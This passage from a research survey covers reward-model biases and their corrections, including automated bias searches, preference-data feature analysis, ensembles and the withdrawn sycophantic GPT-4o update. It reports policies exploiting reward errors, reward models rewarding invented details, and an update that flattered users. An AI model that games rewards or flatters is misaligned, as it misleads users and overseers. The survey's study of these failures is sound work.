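In all eight runs with labels for only one cue, the other cue hurt accuracy more than it did under ordinary training. Li and colleagues describe this as correcting one shortcut and amplifying another. But accuracy on images where both cues mislead improved in all eight runs. Labels for both cues reduced the harm from each, though accuracy on ordinary images fell from 98% to between 71% and 92%.

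Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how both results can occur together. In a simplified linear classifier, each cue has a fixed strength, and the classifier gets an image right if

strength of the real evidence + strengths of helpful cues − strengths of misleading cues > 0.

A full correction removes a cue's strength from the sum. Suppose the real evidence has strength 1, the background 3 and the object 2. When only the object misleads, the total is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, and the classifier is right. After a correction for the background, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, and the classifier is wrong, because the object's strength is unchanged and the background no longer offsets it. When both cues mislead, the same correction improves the total from −4 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, correcting more cues never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group of images, although it can lower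 accuracy on other groups.

Tests on bird photographs with two misleading cues, the background and a watermark, fit this account. Correcting for the background raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. The losses can be much larger when many cues remain. In a test with eight artificial cues, correcting for four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

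The guarantee for the worst-affected group does not extend to reward models, because a classifier receives a fixed set of images, whereas an optimised policy produces its own responses in proportions that depend on the reward. In the three-feature model at fixed β, even an exact correction lowers average true reward whenever σ is positive. Harm also arises differently in the two models. In Alavi's model, one cue can compensate for another even though the cues are independent once the right answer is fixed, whereas in the three-feature model, confidence changes only if it is correlated with length.

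Tests of image classifiers also use incomplete lists of shortcuts. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit unknown ones, and that the usual evaluations check mainly for known ones. Alavi derives an upper limit on a classifier's error after correction, but the limit covers only cues the researcher thought to alter.

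Li and colleagues found an overlooked cue in ImageNet, a widely used image dataset. Many of its training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and classifiers had learned to associate the watermark with cartons. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every test image, the accuracy of a standard classifier fell by 25.4 points. Corrections for texture and background, two already known cues, left the drop almost unchanged, at 25.9 and 25.0 points. A correction for the watermark reduced the drop to 5.8 points.

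## Searches for error directions nobody has named

Developers can correct for length because they know it is a problem and can count tokens, but they have no such starting point for the undescribed error e. Researchers have usually found parts of e by testing for features they suspected or by noticing odd behaviour in a trained model. Several groups have now automated the search, using language models to describe candidate features in plain words. Researchers can add any confirmed feature to the list required for Lamparth and colleagues' test for bias substitution, although no search can show that the list is complete.

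### Searching a reward model's scores

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Theirs was the audit that turned up the reward for triple spaces. They define a bias as an attribute that raises a response's score although a judge dislikes it. To measure both effects, they have a language model rewrite a response twice, once with the attribute and once without it, changing as little else as possible. For an attribute A they compute

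R(A) = average of (score with A − score without A),

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, counting ties as half.

A is a bias if R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below 0.5. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stands in for people.

The search has four stages:

1. The researchers write 20 topics, such as requests for help with Python errors or questions about made-up events, and language models turn each topic into a varied set of prompts.
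2. Several open models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads the answers to a prompt with their scores and proposes attributes that are more common among the high-scoring ones. The researchers don't tell it that they are looking for biases, because it might then list the ones it already knows.
3. They measure R and J for every candidate, keep those that best combine a high R with a low J, and ask a language model for variations on the survivors. They repeat this stage several times.
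4. They test the remaining candidates on new prompts with three different rewriting models, and raise the bar for significance in proportion to the number of candidates. Finally, they remove duplicates and anything that people would not mind.

This left 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 had significant effects on both the reward model and the judge. The candidates included ending an answer about code with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and answering a request for TikTok ideas in long paragraphs. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the ten were new. They call the triple spaces their most surprising result. They also found that the reward model rewards invented content, an effect for which there was already evidence.

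The triple spaces show why the repeated variations matter. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, and the search developed the idea from there:

| Round | Attribute | Average change in score | How often the judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
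| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalised typos, so a search that stopped after the initial proposals would have missed the reward for extra spaces. Wang and colleagues compared searches with one, three and five rounds, each with the same total number of candidates. The five-round search did best, but they ran each version only once.

A bias in the reward model may not reach the policy. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the text they tested may be very unlike anything the reference policy writes. At β = 0.5, an extra 0.41 points multiplies the odds of a response by only 2.3, so a policy that almost never triple-spaces its answers would still rarely do so. Invented details are more serious, because language models produce them readily and the score increase is larger. When they rewrote answers about a fictitious event with specific, subtly false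 details, the score rose by 2.5 points on average, although the judge preferred those versions only 16% of the time. At the same β, 2.5 points multiplies the odds by about 150.

### What such a search can miss

Wang and colleagues tested whether the proposals overlook real biases by planting biases toward three features that a simple text search can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. They made two copies of a reward model's scores. Responses with the feature got a bonus in one copy and an equal penalty in the other, which stood in for the judge's scores. They then added random noise to both copies. The proposing model could still name the planted feature when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Detection depended more on how common the feature was, and it worked best when a good share of the sampled responses had the feature and a good share lacked it. These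 estimates are rough because each setting had only ten trials.

Rare features are therefore the hardest to find, and optimisation can make them common. In the earlier example, it raised the frequency of a bad response from one in a thousand to three in four. A sample of 64 responses taken before optimisation would have had only a 6% chance of containing that response. Varying the candidates helps because a variation can describe something that no sampled response contains.

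The researchers wrote the search's 20 topics by hand, which also limits what it can find. On 512 varied prompts, the Skywork model rewarded only one of seven formatting features, bold text. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly rewarded lists, a preference that an average over all prompts would have hidden.

More basically, the search can only find features on which the reward model and the judge disagree. If both overrate a feature, J(A) is above 0.5 and the search discards it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) compares the reward model with people instead. It keeps a proposed feature only if the reward model disagreed with the human choice on the pair that feature was proposed for, and if it passes a counterfactual test in both directions, presumably adding the feature and taking it away. GPT-5.5 then merges and filters the results. But the search starts from only 50 pairs per reward model,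 so it has about a 60% chance of missing a feature that decides one pair in a hundred.

Some errors may have no useful description in words. For example, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models can score meaningless text above good answers.

### Features in the preference data

Some of a reward model's errors come from its preference data, where researchers can look for them before training anything. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven datasets in three steps:

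1. They convert the two responses in each pair into embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few active features out of a larger set, then learns 32 features of these differences. About four are active in any one pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the responses. Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with its activity.
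3. They estimate how each feature affects people's choices with a logistic regression, P(first response preferred) = σ(c₀ + c₁ · feature + c₂ · difference in word count). The last term means that a feature gets credit only for what it predicts beyond length.

Movva and colleagues measured how much of the preference signal the features capture using AUC, a measure of predictive accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features reached 0.672 on average, while a reward model trained on the same data reached 0.766. The researchers calculate that the features account for 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance and 84% of the embeddings' improvement. This implies that more than half of the third the features miss was already absent from the embeddings. That third may contain real quality, unnamed errors, or both. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct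 answers, so these figures apply only to subjective conversations.

Across five of the datasets, 47 features significantly predicted people's choices. Three outside researchers rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful. In one dataset, annotators had written explanations of their choices, which the method did not use. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the response pair's active features, compared with 33% for the same number of randomly chosen inactive features.

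Movva and colleagues don't say how many of the 47 were new either. Two features, direct answers and structured formatting, mattered in every dataset, and both were already well known. Most of the rest were specific to one dataset. Their method found more than 1.5 times as many significant features as an earlier method that asks a language model to explain the choices. The next table gives examples, with the change in win rate at equal length.

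| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, points | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena votes | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena votes | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
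| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Jokes instead of giving advice | +3 | 11% |

As with length, someone still has to decide whether a feature should affect the reward, and the answer can depend on the prompt. In Community Alignment, a collection of conversations about values, annotators strongly disliked answers that emphasised sustainability. Three quarters of them placed themselves at the political centre or left, so they probably weren't hostile to the subject. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. The annotators' choices were reasonable, but a reward model trained on them could learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even in answers to questions about it.

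Combining datasets can hide preferences that differ between them. Jokes raised a response's win rate in the Reddit and LMArena data but lowered it in Anthropic's. A reward model trained on all three might show no overall preference for jokes and still overrate them on some prompts.

The method can also find only features that differ within pairs. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the data provide no evidence about formality, and how a reward model scores it depends on what the model learned elsewhere. In an earlier search, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a similar kind of network to the internals of a reward model instead, but reported that it had not found all the features that affected the reward.

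### From a discovered feature to a correction

Refusals in LMArena are a complete example of an unknown error being found and corrected. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that refusing was usually appropriate, but users had voted for the other response, which often contained unsafe content. A reward model trained on these votes chose correctly in only 8.9% of the safety comparisons in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%.

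Movva and colleagues then swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained the reward model. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and its accuracy on the rest of the benchmark did not change significantly. The correction took little effort because the feature identified which training pairs to change. It also relied on people who could tell a proper refusal from an unnecessary one, which is easier than deciding how long an answer should be. They tested the corrected reward model's rankings but did not train a policy against it.

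The same swap affects leaderboards built on these votes. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the scores of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, and Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Arena's style control would not make this adjustment, because its style features don't include refusal.

### A direction that is hard to remove

Fein and colleagues found a feature that can be measured but may not be easy to correct. They asked whether reward models favour text that resembles the writing of a particular language model. Let s be the average log-probability per byte that a language model assigns to a response. Predictable text gets a high s from every model, so the researchers compare each model with the others:

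style score for model m = s for model m − median s for the other models.

They calculated this for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 4,800 responses to real users' prompts, and correlated it with the scores of the five reward models they had tested for length bias. The rank correlations averaged only 0.08 to 0.12 in size. But every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the styles of individual language models. By Fein and colleagues' rough measure, such a style accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranks responses.

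These correlations are pooled across prompts, and correlations within a single prompt may differ. Some of the effect may also reflect real differences in quality, if the phrasing typical of a stronger model tends to accompany better answers.

Fein and colleagues argue that removing a single direction from the activations would not be enough, because style is entangled with content and its effect on the score has several sources that vary with the prompt. They group this style bias with sycophancy, which the same correction had not fixed. Measuring a model's style requires that model's probabilities, so they could not test for the styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, although text from those models is common in preference data. The bias could give a policy extra reward just because it is built on a model whose style the reward model scores more highly.

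The language model that a reward model is built from may contribute to such preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten open reward models and found that they differed along several dimensions of human value, depending on their base language model. An error inherited this way may be absent from the preference data.

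### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Naming an error direction doesn't help if nobody measures it before release. Sycophancy was already a well-known failing of models trained on human preferences when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

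*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably increased the shift toward sycophancy. The account does not report how much each change contributed.

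The update looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as models mirroring the user, but had not made that work part of the process. The trial with users could not make up for the missing evaluation, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, namely whether people liked the answers. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy.

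### Corrections that need no named feature

Other methods make an assumption about the error without naming the feature. *RRM* (robust reward model; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the error does not depend on the prompt, and moves responses between prompts to create extra training pairs. A response written for the prompt is labeled better than one written for a different prompt, and two responses written for other prompts are labeled a tie. Suppose preferred responses in the original data often contain lists. In the new pairs, a list written for another prompt loses or ties, so a list alone no longer predicts the winner. The same pairs work against any other feature that appears regardless of the prompt, even one nobody has identified.

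The method raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained by DPO on the new reward model's choices had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for one trained on the original's. The method cannot expose errors that depend on the prompt. A sycophantic answer agrees with a belief stated in its own prompt, so it looks relevant there and irrelevant elsewhere, just as a good answer does. The ties may also remove credit for qualities that are good on any prompt, such as clear writing.

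Ensembles rest on the assumption that different reward models make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained several reward models on the same preferences and combined their scores, for instance by taking the average or the lowest. If each model's error has variance 1 and the errors of any two models have correlation c, the average of k models has an error variance of

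c + (1 − c)/k.

With c = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6, and no number of models reduces it below 0.5. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in later training, as the formula predicts if separate pretraining makes errors less alike. Neither kind eliminated over-optimisation, because all the members shared some errors. For example, if annotators favour long answers, every member can learn to favour them too, and the ensemble then looks confident because its members agree.

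*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) assumes that expert answers show what good responses look like, and refits the reward to them throughout training. The expert answers come from prompting GPT-5.1, not from people. A logistic classifier learns to distinguish them from the policy's answers using eight features: a language model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of several topics, and length. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that an answer came from an expert.

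When the researchers fitted this classifier once and froze it, it gave longer answers higher scores. The policy started from a model fine-tuned on the expert answers, which averaged 532 tokens, but its responses grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By then the classifier scored a policy answer above an expert one about 92% of the time. Refitting the classifier prevents this because once the policy's answers are longer than the experts', length becomes evidence that an answer came from the policy, and the next version of the classifier penalises it. With refitting, responses stayed near 648 tokens, even though length was still among the features.

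Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained policies with the original Qwen2.5-3B model:

| Features and starting point | Win rate, frozen reward | Win rate, refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| With length, fine-tuned model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length, fine-tuned model | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| With length, original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Without length, original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Refitting saved the fine-tuned policy from a large loss, but leaving length out of the reward worked almost as well. For policies that started from the original model, leaving length out did 12 points better than including it and refitting. The case for refitting is therefore strongest when a developer wants the reward to depend on a feature and expects the policy to exploit it.

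The method is similar to holding length fixed, except that the target is the experts' length instead of the reference policy's. This lets the policy learn a better length if the experts' responses have one, but the target also includes any bad habits the experts have. The developer does not have to predict which of the eight features the policy will exploit. But those features are the classifier's only inputs, so even repeated refitting cannot correct an error that leaves all eight unchanged.
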